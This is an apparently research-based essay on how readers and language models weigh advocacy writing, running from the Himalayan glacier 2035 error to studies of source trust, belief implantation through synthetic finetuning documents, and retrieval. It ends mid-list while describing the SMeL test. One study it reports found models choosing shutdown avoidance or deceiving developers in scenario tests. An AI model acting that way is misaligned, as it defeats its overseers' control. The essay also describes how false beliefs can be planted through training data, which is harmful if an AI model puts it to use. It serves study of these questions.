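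In the same article, Chettri quoted a "recent study" by the International Commission for Snow and Ice as finding that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 "if the present rate continues". Chettri then quoted Syed Hasnain, who chaired the commission's working group on the region, as saying that it might happen much sooner. Banerjee and Collins (2010), in *Drilling Down*, checked the original documents and found that Hasnain was the only credited author of the commission's report, so Chettri's two sources were really one. They also found nothing in the report resembling the quotation attributed to it, and Cogley and colleagues add that it gave no date for the glaciers' disappearance. The report was not yet finished; *Melting into thin air*, a companion article in Down To Earth, reported that the working group would submit the final version that July. Hasnain denies having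 given such a date, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Himalayan glaciers gone by 2035?*.

Fred Pearce's interview with Hasnain appeared in New Scientist in June 1999. Pearce presented the research as unpublished and unreviewed, as Carbon Brief's *Glaciergate a year on* notes. Newspapers picked up the story at once. The Independent's *Himalayan glaciers are melting fast* reports Hasnain's warning that glaciers "could disappear" from the central and eastern Himalayas by 2035. The Irish Times' *Melting glaciers threaten disaster in Nepal* opens by predicting the disappearance of most Himalayan glaciers by then, without "could" or the restriction to two regions, but its next paragraph gives a softer version.

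Meanwhile, news reports were crediting the prediction to increasingly authoritative sources. edie's *Himalayan glaciers are the melting faster than ever* credits it to a statement by the commission. In a later feature, The Independent called the commission the UN's, although it belonged to an association of scientists. A reader would reasonably trust a statement from either body more than one man's remark to a reporter.

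WWF's *An Overview of Glaciers, Glacier Retreat, and Subsequent Impacts* (2005) contains the claim twice. The first time, WWF named Hasnain and New Scientist and wrote that "most of" the glaciers would vanish within 40 years. In the chapter on India, WWF left out both "most of" and Hasnain's name. That chapter also attributed the 2035 prediction, with its condition, to the commission and called the New Scientist prediction "equally disturbing", as if it were a separate prediction. WWF left out Pearce's warning that nobody had reviewed the research. A few paragraphs before the first mention, WWF had also cited forecasts that up to a quarter of the world's mountain glacier mass could disappear by 2050 and up to half by 2100, which are hard to reconcile with the Himalaya having no glaciers in 2035.

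IPCC (2007) kept the condition about the present rate but left out Hasnain, the commission and Kotlyakov, and presented the claim as the panel's own. Its one citation, to WWF, follows the sentence about 500,000 square kilometres, which does not appear in WWF's report.

Banerjee and Collins think the IPCC copied Down To Earth. The wording and the table of glaciers are nearly identical. In both tables, the Pindari glacier retreats 2,840 metres between 1845 and 1966 at 135.2 metres a year, a rate that comes from dividing by 21 years instead of 121. WWF divided correctly, and the IPCC has since corrected its figure to 23.5. The WWF citation appeared only in the final draft, after a reviewer complained that the section had just one reference. Banerjee and Collins suggest that somebody looked for a source and attached a plausible one, but they label this speculation. The shared error is much firmer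 evidence of copying, and it means that WWF, which usually gets much of the blame, may have supplied little more than the citation.

Reviewers noticed some of the problems. David Saltz asked how glaciers that were due to disappear could still cover 100,000 square kilometres, and the authors conceded the point but did not change the text. When the Japanese government questioned the probabilities, the authors inserted "likely" before "shrink". In IPCC usage, "likely" means a probability of more than 66 per cent, so the added hedge gave Kotlyakov's garbled date an official probability. The Hindu reports that the authors did delete a similar sentence from the draft summary for policymakers after the Indian government asked for a supporting reference.

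In its January 2010 correction, the IPCC called the estimates "poorly substantiated" and regretted that its authors had not applied its standards of evidence (IPCC, 2010). It offered no better date but stood by its broader conclusion that the loss of mountain ice would accelerate during the century.

The IPCC's forecast that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 still included Chettri's condition, "if the present rate continues", but this didn't keep readers from being misled. Cogley and colleagues calculate that the glaciers would have had to lose ice 25 times as fast as they did from 1960 to 1999. At the present rate they would have lasted for centuries, so the claim was false even with its condition. A model that preserves an advocate's conditions will still be wrong if the outcome doesn't follow from them.

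By 2008 a diligent reader could have found the claim in seven places: two magazines, two newspapers, a trade website, WWF and the IPCC. A reader who started at 2 per cent and gave each place a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would have reached 26 per cent, but only 3 per cent if they counted all seven as one source. It would be unfair to blame readers who gave the IPCC's version more weight than that, since the panel's review process, which failed here, exists to stop false claims.

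The advocates were right that the glaciers were shrinking. Scientific American's *IPCC Finally Acknowledges Its "Himalayan Blunder"* reports that the panel's next assessment projected glacier losses of 45 per cent by 2100 with 1.8C of warming, and 68 per cent with 3.7C. The Kathmandu Post's *ICIMOD warns glacier loss already extreme at 2°C* (2025) describes newer projections in which the wider Hindu Kush Himalaya keeps only a quarter of its 2020 ice at 2C. ICIMOD (2026), a research centre for the region's mountains, finds that the rate of ice loss has doubled since 2000. Anyone who decided after the 2010 correction that the glaciers were safe made a worse mistake than the reader at 26 per cent.

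### Misleading with true statements

An advocate can badly mislead readers without writing a false sentence. *Strategic Argumentation*, an economic theory paper, gives everyday examples, such as a lobbyist who hides an unfavourable analysis or a journalist who omits unwelcome facts about a favourite candidate.

Suppose researchers have carried out 20 independent studies of whether data centres raise bills. Each study finds a rise with probability 0.8 if there is a real effect and 0.2 if there is none. A campaigner accurately quotes three studies that found a rise. A trusting reader who starts with a 0.20 probability of a real effect gives each study a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, multiplies these to get 64, and ends at 0.94. But the campaigner chose those three studies and left out the other 17. At least three of the 20 would almost certainly find a rise if the effect is real, and would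 do so with probability 0.79 if it isn't. The three quoted studies together therefore justify a ratio of only about 1 / 0.79 = 1.26, and the reader should end at 0.24.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, worked out when a reader can learn the truth from biased sources. In their setting, interested parties can withhold information, but anything they disclose can be verified. Suppose a trade association knows how much bills rose near its members' data centres, and readers know only that the figure is 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent, all equally likely. If readers took silence to mean the average, 20, an association with a figure of 0 or 10 would publish it. Silence would then mean 20, 30 or 40, with an average of 30, so an association with 20 would publish too. That would leave 30 and 40, with an average of 35, so an association with 30 would also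 publish, and only one with 40 would stay silent. A reader who understands this can correctly assume the worst about anything withheld, even when the only source is thoroughly biased.

That reader has to know a lot, including which way the association leans and that it has the figure. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* deals with readers who can't tell what the other side knows, as when Alberto Gonzales, then US attorney general, testified that he could not remember. If the association may never have measured anything, its silence could be innocent, and readers can't tell an association withholding a bad figure from one that has none.

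Milgrom and Roberts find that competition between advocates is not generally enough to lead an unsophisticated or badly informed reader to the truth, but that it can be when the advocates' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition is that, for every possible state of the facts, somebody must want that state known. If a campaign group and the data centre industry have opposing interests, any error in the reader's estimate hurts one of them, and that side has a reason to publish a correction.

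The result covers only claims that readers can verify, and it assumes that they hear both sides. It doesn't help with sentence 4, about what executives privately admit, because the industry cannot disprove a remark by an unnamed person. Weak support like this can even count against a claim. A well-funded campaign that had a board paper about blackouts would quote it, so if the campaign offers only an anonymous admission, the paper probably doesn't exist.

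### The case for discounting advocates

The general argument for giving advocates less weight has four premises.

1. An advocate gains when readers believe a helpful claim, whether or not it is true.
2. People who gain in this way are more likely to make the claim when it is false than equally knowledgeable people who don't.
3. The more likely a source is to make a claim when it is false, the less the source's word raises the claim's probability, other things being equal.
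4. Readers usually can't tell from the text which of an advocate's claims are the false ones.

A reader with nothing else to go on should therefore give an advocate's claim less weight than the same claim from an equally knowledgeable source with no stake in it. The third premise is the odds form of Bayes' rule. Most of the disagreement is about the second premise and about how often the two sources are equally knowledgeable.

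An advocate with an interest in a claim can still be right. In the constructed article, the same motive lay behind sentence 1, which is accurate, and sentence 2, which isn't. Dismissing a claim because of who made it is a fallacy, but discounting a claim doesn't require dismissing it, since a ratio of 1.5 still moves the reader towards the claim. Some advocates also have strong reasons to be accurate. A group that gives evidence to the same regulator every year will lose its influence if officials catch it inventing figures, so its ratio for checkable claims may be close to a disinterested expert's. The same reasoning doesn't apply to its forecasts for 2040, because nobody will be able to check them for years.

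An advocate's sincerity protects against error less than it seems to. Many campaigners took up their cause because the evidence persuaded them, and they believe what they write. But people check welcome claims less carefully than unwelcome ones. The glacier date spread largely in good faith, as Cogley and colleagues say, and the IPCC's chairman was among those who repeated it.

Advocates may also know the most. Patients' groups often know more about living with a disease than most doctors do, and a campaigner who has spent ten years reading applications for grid connections may know more about them than any neutral party. If that campaigner has a 0.95 probability of predicting the rise in bills when it is coming and 0.3 when it isn't, the ratio is about 3.2 and the reader should raise their probability to 0.44. For a neutral columnist who knows little, the figures might be 0.5 and 0.4, which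 give a ratio of 1.25 and a probability of 0.24. The conclusion about equally knowledgeable sources still holds, but it doesn't apply to this pair, and a rule of "prefer the neutral source" would pick the worse one.

Often no neutral source is available. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero (2016) asks what laypeople should do when all the experts may be biased, or when nobody knows which of them are, and suspects that this is our usual situation. Goldman treats interests and biases as only one of five kinds of evidence for judging experts. The others are the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree, the experts' qualifications and independent assessments of them, and their track records. Goldman suggests that track records may be the best of these. A layperson can't check an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse, but can see whether the eclipse happens on the predicted day. Forecasts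 in advocacy writing can be checked in the same way if they give dates and those dates have passed.

A reader who can check the evidence directly has less need to consider the advocate's motives. If a campaigner links to the regulator's table of tariffs and the reader finds the number there, the campaigner's motives no longer affect how far to trust that number, though they still matter when judging the choice of table.

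### When the advocate's forecast was closer

Official bodies with no cause to promote also get forecasts wrong. The best-known example is from the IEA, the source of the constructed article's electricity figures. Around 2010, its reference scenario projected 30 gigawatts of solar capacity worldwide in 2020, and its much more optimistic solar roadmap projected 210. Greenpeace, which campaigns for renewable energy, projected 439 in its "advanced" scenario. Actual capacity in 2020 was about 773 gigawatts.

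Greenpeace was clearly closer, though Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated*, whose author published a study in *Nature Energy*, stresses that Greenpeace's projections were also too low. RenewEconomy's *Renewable energy boom underestimated by nearly all* reports a similar comparison by Meister Consultants Group for wind and solar, in which only the most aggressive projections, such as Greenpeace's, came close. The gap persisted in later editions. For 2020, Greenpeace's advanced scenario rose to 844 gigawatts, 9 per cent too high, while the IEA's main scenario of 2016 had 481, 38 per cent too low. That IEA scenario projected 949 gigawatts worldwide in 2030, but the world already had 1,185 by 2022.

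Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* discusses a graph by Auke Hoekstra that shows how the IEA went wrong. Each year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest installations, then projected that annual installations would stay about flat. Because successive editions repeated the same assumption, finding the same outlook in ten of them provided roughly one piece of evidence, as with the five websites.

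Greenpeace probably deserves less credit than the raw comparison suggests. These were scenarios, and the IEA's reference case was never meant to include the new policies that later helped solar grow. Greenpeace also published several scenarios. Its less ambitious "[r]evolution" scenario from around 2010 had 335 gigawatts in 2020, and its reference case had only 80, so picking the advanced one afterwards is selective. A group that promotes solar power would also have published a high number in almost any circumstances, including ones where solar stayed expensive, so a single accurate high forecast is only modest evidence of skill.

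A reader in 2010 who ignored Greenpeace because of its motives and adopted the IEA's forecast of 30 gigawatts would have been wrong by a factor of more than 25. The IEA is an excellent source on existing solar capacity, but for years it was poor at forecasting growth. A source's reliability depends on the kind of claim, so a single rating for a whole outlet is not enough. The IEA's solar record is a reason to put wide margins on its 1,000 terawatt-hour figure for data centres, but it doesn't show which way that figure will err, because the agency's method for data centres may have quite different faults.

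### Confident experts

The disinterested forecaster's ratio of 7 may also be too high. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, spent almost 20 years collecting predictions from people who were paid to comment on politics and economics. *Expert Political Judgment* describes the method. Each expert rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, for instance that a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Tetlock then waited to see which outcome occurred.

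Tetlock's study covered 284 experts and 82,361 predictions, according to a review of *Superforecasting*, his later book with Dan Gardner. About 15 per cent of the events that the experts had given little or no chance did happen, and about 27 per cent of their sure things did not. A reader who took "certain" to mean "73 per cent likely" would therefore have been about right on average. Tetlock also found that experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many, and that those most in demand with the media tended to be more overconfident. The experts in the study were answering a researcher's questions, and they would have had more reason to exaggerate in a newspaper column, with readers to win over.

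Vague wording does not solve the problem of forecasts stated as fact. In Hidden Brain's *Guessing Games*, Tetlock says that when people translate "a distinct possibility" into a number, their answers range from about 20 to 80 per cent. A pundit who uses the phrase can claim success whatever happens, and nobody can score the forecast.

Expertise can improve some kinds of forecast without improving others. *Long range subjective probability* returns to questions that Tetlock put to experts in 1988 and 1997, some of which nobody could fully settle until 2022. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. The philosopher Mizrahi holds, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements,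 or even than chance, and that experts suffer from much the same biases. That seems too strong as a general rule. Still, a reader could not have told from the experts' confidence alone which kind of forecast their expertise had improved.

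## What models learn from advocacy writing in training

During training, a model can learn to weigh sources only indirectly, from patterns across many documents. Training has no step equivalent to a reader discounting a sentence because they distrust the campaigner who wrote it.

### Learning what people say

Suppose 100 training documents contain the phrase "by 2030, household bills in the county will rise by". Campaigners wrote 70 of them and continue with "40 per cent". The energy regulator wrote the other 30 and continues with "10 per cent". If a model can't tell the two kinds of document apart, and gives "40" the probability p and "10" the rest, its average loss is

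L(p) = −0.7 ln(p) − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

This is lowest at p = 0.7, where it is about 0.61. The best prediction is the share of documents that make the claim. If the campaigners published more and accounted for 90 of the 100 documents, the best p would be 0.9, even though the county's bills had not changed.

A model can predict the figure better if it picks up on who is writing. It could use a byline, a web address or a campaigner's favourite phrases to put nearly all the probability on "40" in the campaigners' documents and on "10" in the regulator's, and the loss would fall almost to zero. But learning who gives which figure would still leave the model with no basis for choosing between them when a user asks about bills.

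That reason has to come from other text. Statistics, tariff tables and forum complaints contain evidence of past bills. If the regulator's older statements match that evidence better than the campaigners' do, a model that relies on the regulator will predict such text better, and training rewards that. A model could learn which sources to trust this way, but only from claims that other text supports or contradicts. No text yet records what happened in 2030, so for sentence 3 of the constructed article, a model can at best rely on how much it learned to trust the source from older claims.

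Training seems to favour the truth only weakly when the text gives no clue to its source. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59 per cent of the total probability it assigned to the correct and all possible wrong solutions. Copying the frequencies in the training text would have given 50 per cent. The advantage disappeared, with the correct solution at 49 per cent, when the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule for each type of problem. Larger models, of up to 3 billion parameters, showed the same contrast.

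When a false rule was consistent, models' preferences depended largely on how often it appeared in training. Models preferred the false solution in 72 per cent of comparisons when it made up 60 per cent of the training examples, and in 90 per cent when it made up 80 per cent. Krestnikov also altered Wikipedia paragraphs, for instance by changing every "France" to "Japan", and models trained on an even mix of true and altered paragraphs did not prefer the true ones. However, models slightly preferred the true solutions when another false rule corrupted only a single step of each solution, so consistency may not fully explain the results.

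These models are tiny by current standards and mostly learned arithmetic. Still, the result is a bad sign for advocacy writing, because campaigns try to be consistent. Ten groups that reprint a press release will all repeat the same error, whereas ten bloggers who each misremember a figure will get it wrong in different ways.

### Learning to trust a source

The idea that a model might learn which sources to trust comes largely from *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023). The researchers finetuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on facts about 4,000 famous people. In most of the data, they replaced names with made-up aliases, so a question might ask what "xyz" did, with the answer "Queen". Separate training examples, which they called definitions, linked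 an alias to a name, as in "xyz Cleopatra". Each definition began with a random six-character tag that stood for a source.

The experiment had two stages.

1. The model trained on definitions together with questions and answers. Definitions with one tag always matched the answers. Definitions with the other tag never did: one might link "abc" to Socrates while the answers about "abc" described somebody else.
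2. The same model trained on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag. This stage contained no questions, so nothing in it rewarded the model for treating the tags differently.

The researchers then asked about the new aliases, and the model answered better when the definition had carried the reliable tag. Because the tags were random strings, the difference could only have come from the first stage.

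The model's loss on the two kinds of definition was practically identical, so it had learned to predict both equally well, but it made more use of one kind when answering questions. It had learned to distinguish between a claim being stated and a claim being true, although nobody had added a term for that distinction to the loss.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the differences "small but significant". They plot the scores, averaged over 20 runs, instead of giving a single summary figure. The gap was relatively larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias. The effect first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. It appeared only when the name came last in the definition.

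In another version of the experiment, the researchers made the tags wrong some of the time. The model ignored a tag that was right half the time, and relied on tags more as their reliability rose. At 95 per cent reliability, it absorbed false definitions with the good tag more than true definitions with the bad one, even though the training answers contradicted the false ones. A model can thus accept the occasional errors of a source that is nearly always right, much as people accepted the IPCC's mistaken glacier date.

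One exception involved a third tag, which first appeared in the second stage. When asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with this new tag than on those with the reliable tag. The researchers are unsure why, and the reliable tag did better when they merged the two stages into one. If the anomaly is real, the first stage may have taught the model to discount the unreliable tag more than to favor the reliable one. The model would then treat an unfamiliar source, such as a campaign group's new website, as reliable by default.

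The researchers' main explanation concerns gradients. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the loss on an example fastest, and training steps the opposite way. If g_def is the gradient for a definition and g_q the gradient for a related question, a training step of size η on the definition changes the loss on the question by about

−η (g_def · g_q)

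A definition helps more with a question when their gradients are more closely aligned. After the first stage, the gradients were better aligned for definitions with the reliable tag, including definitions the model had not yet trained on. The cause of this alignment remains unclear. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) offers a higher-level description, in which the model infers a hidden fact, that a source is reliable, from other training data that support the source's claims.

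The model probably doesn't look up the source when it answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to detect which tag an alias had originally come with, but the classifier failed with the standard word order. So a model could rely more on good sources without being able to identify where a particular claim came from.

### When naming an institution made no difference

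Real documents seldom carry a tag that predicts their accuracy so reliably, but they do name universities, agencies and experts. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether such names affect what a model learns in *Believe It or Not*, a larger study of how to implant false beliefs. Here, a model "believes" a claim if it answers questions and reasons about related matters as if the claim were true.

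The researchers worked mainly with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and 24 false claims, usually implanting one at a time. One claim was that cakes bake best at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For each claim, language models wrote 40,000 documents that treated it as true, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers finetuned Llama on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

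After finetuning, the model treated most of the claims as true, except some that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity. It used the claims it had learned in practical tasks and often defended them through a four-turn debate with another model. Telling it that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense lowered its belief in them only slightly.

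The researchers then had a language model rewrite the documents in several ways. One version attributed the claims to well-known, credible people and institutions, another to believable invented ones, and a third removed every affiliation. Belief was about the same in all three. Replacing technical language with plain language lowered belief on some tests, but this also made the documents more generic, so the cause is uncertain.

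The researchers started with poor documents that were vague, sometimes contradicted the intended story and still contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]", then revised one feature at a time. Making the documents agree with one another substantially raised the model's belief in the claim, as did making them restate it clearly. Making them look more realistic had much less effect.

Belief in a claim usually emerged after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and on the harder tests it kept growing as more were added. For the more plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents instilled belief about as well as writing new ones. Varying the documents had little effect on answers to direct questions about a claim, but it greatly increased the claim's influence on answers to related questions.

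An effective press campaign has most of these features, because it repeats one plainly stated message in as many newspapers, blogs and briefings as possible. All 40,000 documents about a claim also came from a single description a few paragraphs long. By the reasoning about copied websites, they should have counted as roughly one source, but training did not discount them in this way.

### Documents that carry a warning

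An obvious precaution is to tell the model that a document is false. Slocum and colleagues began every document with a sentence saying that the text was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, they added a summary of which parts were untrue. In a third, they called each text a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

These warnings lowered belief in egregious claims that conflict with basic science or history, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. When the researchers asked models directly whether such documents were trustworthy, the models easily spotted the warning. Either they didn't apply that ability during training, or they applied it and absorbed the claim anyway.

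A different instruction did work when the researchers put it at the start of training conversations. It told the model that a set of claims was false and that it must pretend they were true. When they removed the instruction after training, the model no longer treated the claims as true. They suggest that training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. Putting the same instruction at the top of documents instead of conversations made the model less likely to treat the claims as true, but didn't reliably prevent it.

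Labels such as "opinion", "sponsored" or "press release" are much milder than a statement that the whole document is a lie, so they are unlikely to protect a model better, at least when they appear only as words at the top of a page. A developer who wants to limit what a model absorbs from advocacy writing probably has to change the training data or the training method.

### How the two studies fit together

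In the experiment with random tags, the model's other training examples showed which tag to trust. The finetuning data of Slocum and colleagues had no such examples. Every document in a run supported the same claim, whatever source it named, so noticing the source did not help the model. The amount of text may also have hidden a modest effect, since naming a famous university can't raise belief much when 40,000 documents have already pushed it close to its maximum.

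Ordinary training does leave models with some ranking of sources. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) finds that models that handle both images and text carry assumptions about the credibility of eight news outlets. These assumptions correlate with one professional service's ratings, with some miscalibrations. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that models shown conflicting texts prefer the source with the higher presumed credibility. But a model can learn that one newspaper is less reliable than another without discounting the less reliable paper's claims during training. The ignored warnings suggest that the gap between ranking sources and discounting their claims can be wide.

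Neither study included a model trained on real campaign material alongside the evidence that would discredit it, so it is too early to say that models learn to trust better sources in a way that protects them from advocacy.

### Claims that nothing contradicts

Slocum and colleagues sorted their false claims by how hard each should be to implant. The most plausible group concerned events after the model's training cutoff, the date its training text ends. One of these claims was that in January 2025 Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Llama's training text contained nothing that contradicted this claim.

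To judge a forecast, such as the statement that bills will rise by 40 per cent, a model can likewise rely only on rival forecasts and general knowledge, such as how fast bills usually rise. Prior plausibility mattered a great deal. The probability that the model assigned to a false answer before finetuning predicted fairly well how strongly it adopted the claim.

The researchers also implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, then trained a classifier to find any consistent difference between true and false statements in the model's internal activity. The classifier detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed every one about events after the cutoff and three of the five about recent events before it. A developer who inspects a model's internals for absorbed forecasts might therefore struggle most to find the plausible ones.

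But these results need careful interpretation. The researchers started from surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and implanted the claim that they hadn't happened. The false versions were often more plausible than the truth, so the model tended to favour them even before finetuning. On open-ended questions, the model also declined to answer 50 per cent of the time before finetuning and 20 per cent afterwards because the event was too recent, and the scores exclude those cases.

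None of the 24 claims was a forecast in the sense used here. They described the present or past, so they had no words like "will" or "by 2030" to mark them as unsettled. A model might learn that a statement is a forecast along with what it predicts, and competing forecasts are usually published on contested subjects. For example, the IEA's projections for data centres appear in many of the same news archives as the campaigners' versions.

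Finetuning on one claim is also far more concentrated than pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large collection of general text. The 40,000 documents contained about 20 million tokens (words or parts of words) and made up half of the finetuning documents. They would make up 0.004 per cent of a pretraining run of 500 billion tokens. Slocum and colleagues found that such narrow training made the model bring up an implanted claim where it didn't belong. When asked how US regulators evaluate drugs for rare neurological diseases, one model gave an implanted falsehood about a particular drug as its example. Mixing in web pages and starting each document with a special marker reduced this but did not eliminate it.

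The threshold of 2,000 to 10,000 documents is therefore no guide to how many press releases it would take to change a commercial chatbot. The number could be far higher because of the dilution and the opposing evidence, or it might be lower for an obscure local claim that only campaigners have written about. Across several model families, belief stayed level or rose with model size, and letting a reasoning model think for longer barely reduced it.

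### Adding source addresses to training text

If models ignore sources partly because the training text seldom identifies them consistently, developers could label the sources themselves. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. They trained the model to predict the text but not the domain. For the last 10 per cent of training they removed the domains so that the model would also work without them.

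A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 per cent over ten benchmarks. It matched a standard model trained on 240 billion tokens while using a third less data. A standard model trained on 160 billion tokens averaged 55.7 per cent.

The researchers then replaced every address with a meaningless code, and the average was again 56.7, so the result evidently didn't depend on the meaning of words like "wikipedia". Gao and colleagues conclude that showing which documents belong together is enough, and they offer two possible reasons. The model may learn to prioritise useful sources, or it may just form a better organised representation of its training text without learning which groups are good.

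We can't use the coded addresses to decide between these. Krasheninnikov's tags were also meaningless strings, and a model learned to treat text marked with one of them as more reliable. A model could likewise learn to trust text marked with a code that always appears on pages from a good encyclopaedia, provided other training text supports what those pages say.

The model scored 60.9 per cent on a test of common sense when the questions came after the address of factmonster.com, a trivia site, and 53.6 per cent when they came after the address of the message board 4chan. A model that trusted some sites more than others would behave this way, but so would one that had only learned who says what, because it would imitate a site where people often get things wrong. TruthfulQA, the benchmark closest to the present problem, tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods. Addresses raised the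 score on it from 35.2 to 38.5, while filtering the data or adding more of it raised the score to 37.8. That difference means little, because each method had only one training run.

A follow-up only partly supports the original finding. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters and found that a model trained with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained the standard way on 100 billion. The benefit appeared with five worked examples in the prompt but largely vanished with none. They could not reproduce the result of Gao and colleagues' exact method, possibly because they used different data, models and tests.

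Fan and colleagues also tried labelling each document with a quality score. This should have taught trust more directly, but it gave no clear benefit. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that finer-grained quality scores speed up training about as much as web addresses do, but that coarse labels don't help and combining scores with addresses adds nothing. If the model were using the scores to decide what to believe, even coarse labels ought to have helped somewhat. The need for fine detail fits better with the model using scores to group documents, though none of these experiments tested belief directly.

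To find out whether a model learns from source addresses which sources to trust, a researcher would have to train it on accurate claims from one set of addresses and false claims from another, add new claims from each set that conflict, and then ask about those new claims without giving an address. This would apply Krasheninnikov's design to pretraining. Until someone runs this experiment, source addresses are best regarded as an easy way to train models faster that might also help them judge sources.

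### Filtering and dating the text

Before training, developers commonly filter documents for quality by scoring pages with an automatic classifier and keeping the highest-scoring ones. Fan and colleagues, for example, used scores from a classifier that rates how educational a page is. A campaign group's polished report, full of figures and explanations, could score well, while a regulator's bare table of tariffs might score badly. Such a filter selects for good writing and useful content, which often accompany accuracy but don't guarantee it.

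A stricter filter could remove known advocacy sites. The model would then see a campaign's message fewer times, and repetition clearly affects what it learns. But the filter would also remove accurate advocacy, such as the Greenpeace scenarios that predicted solar power more accurately than the IEA's. A model that had seen little advocacy might also be worse at recognising it later. Neither filter teaches the model anything about sources, because the model gives full weight to whatever passes.

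Removing duplicates is a more promising kind of filtering for this purpose, and developers already do it routinely. It brings training closer to the rule that copies add no evidence. It works best on a press release that many sites print word for word. It would miss most of a campaign whose supporters rewrite the message in their own words, and most of the varied documents that Slocum and colleagues generated.

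Dates would especially help models recognize forecasts. Fan and colleagues note that pretraining usually discards timestamps along with authors and sources. If a page were dated 2026, a model would have a clear sign that the page's figure for 2030 was a forecast, even if the writer stated it as fact. Gao and colleagues mention work from 2022 that used timestamps to train models to take account of time.

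A date by itself only groups text by period, but a date combined with a source address could let a model learn the source's track record. The model could link what an agency or a campaign group forecast in 2010 with what other documents later reported for 2020. None of these studies tried the combination, so this is speculative. A model could also learn to trust the wrong sources, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues foresee, if a false story is so common that the documents repeating it seem to confirm one another, as happens with some conspiracy theories.

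### Writing that predicts AI misbehaviour

Some advocacy writing predicts that AI systems will deceive people or resist control. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI affects how models behave. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and gave them scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving the developers. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time. The rate was 31 per cent when the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, 51 per cent when they added synthetic documents about misbehaving AI, and 9 per cent when they added documents about well-behaved AI. On a second set of questions, for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the documents about misbehaviour made no difference, while those about good behaviour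 cut the rate from 40 to 6 per cent. Further training as an assistant weakened these effects but didn't remove them. After that training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the standard model still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for the model trained on examples of good behaviour. The model trained on extra documents about misbehaviour also did better than the standard one. Writing about AI therefore seems to influence models trained on it, but the evidence that extra warnings make them worse is weak. The added documents also included fiction and film plots, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of forecasts.

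## What models do with advocacy writing they retrieve

A model that retrieves an article can look at the article's web address, compare it with other pages and consider whether anyone could yet know that the claim is true. How well it does this depends on the model and on how software processed the article before the model read it.

### From search to answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether data centres will push up electricity bills, and the constructed article is on a campaign group's website. According to Lu and Zhang (2026) in *The Corroboration Illusion*, models that forecast from news commonly rate each page they find for relevance, summarise the highest-rated ones, and then work from the summaries. Systems that answer ordinary questions often do something similar.

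The wording of a query affects which pages a model retrieves. Someone who asks "Why are data centres making bills soar?" assumes the campaigners' conclusion, and a search with the same wording will tend to find pages that share it.

Many systems then rank pages using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts about similar things close together. If q is the embedding of the query and d that of a page, the page's score is usually the cosine of the angle between them:

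sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, point out that this score does not depend on who published the page. Sentence 3, "Household bills in our region will rise by 40 per cent", closely matches the user's question. A regulator's table of tariffs is better evidence, but it shares few words with the question and may rank much lower. Web search engines also use other signals, such as links from other sites, which measure popularity at least as much as accuracy.

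Next, software copies the text out of the page. A visitor to the site would see the group's name, a petition and perhaps a donation button, but the copy may keep only the five sentences and a web address. Filtering by relevance doesn't help, because sentence 3 is relevant whoever wrote it. If the summary then reads "bills to rise 40 per cent, IEA confirms 1,000 terawatt-hours", the model can't tell from the summary that a campaigner wrote either claim. The model has a better chance of noticing at the earlier stage, when it has the full text and the address, and most of the experiments test models at that stage.

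### The SMeL Test

*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) examined whether models act on the quality of what they read. SMeL stands for Synthetic Media Literacy. GPT-4o wrote documents covering 600 invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, so no model could know the answers from training. The documents imitated seven kinds of source. Three were reliable, namely Encyclopaedia Britannica, the New York Times and Wikipedia. The other four were the forum Reddit, the anonymous message board 4chan, a fan-fiction site, and rambling, conspiratorial documents with no known author.

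Each document came with a web address and appeared among irrelevant web pages. The model had instructions to judge the quality of its sources and disregard any it couldn't trust. There were three tasks.

1. **Ignoring dubious sources.** The model sees one unreliable document that answers a factual question, such as the size of an agency's budget. It should say that it doesn't know.
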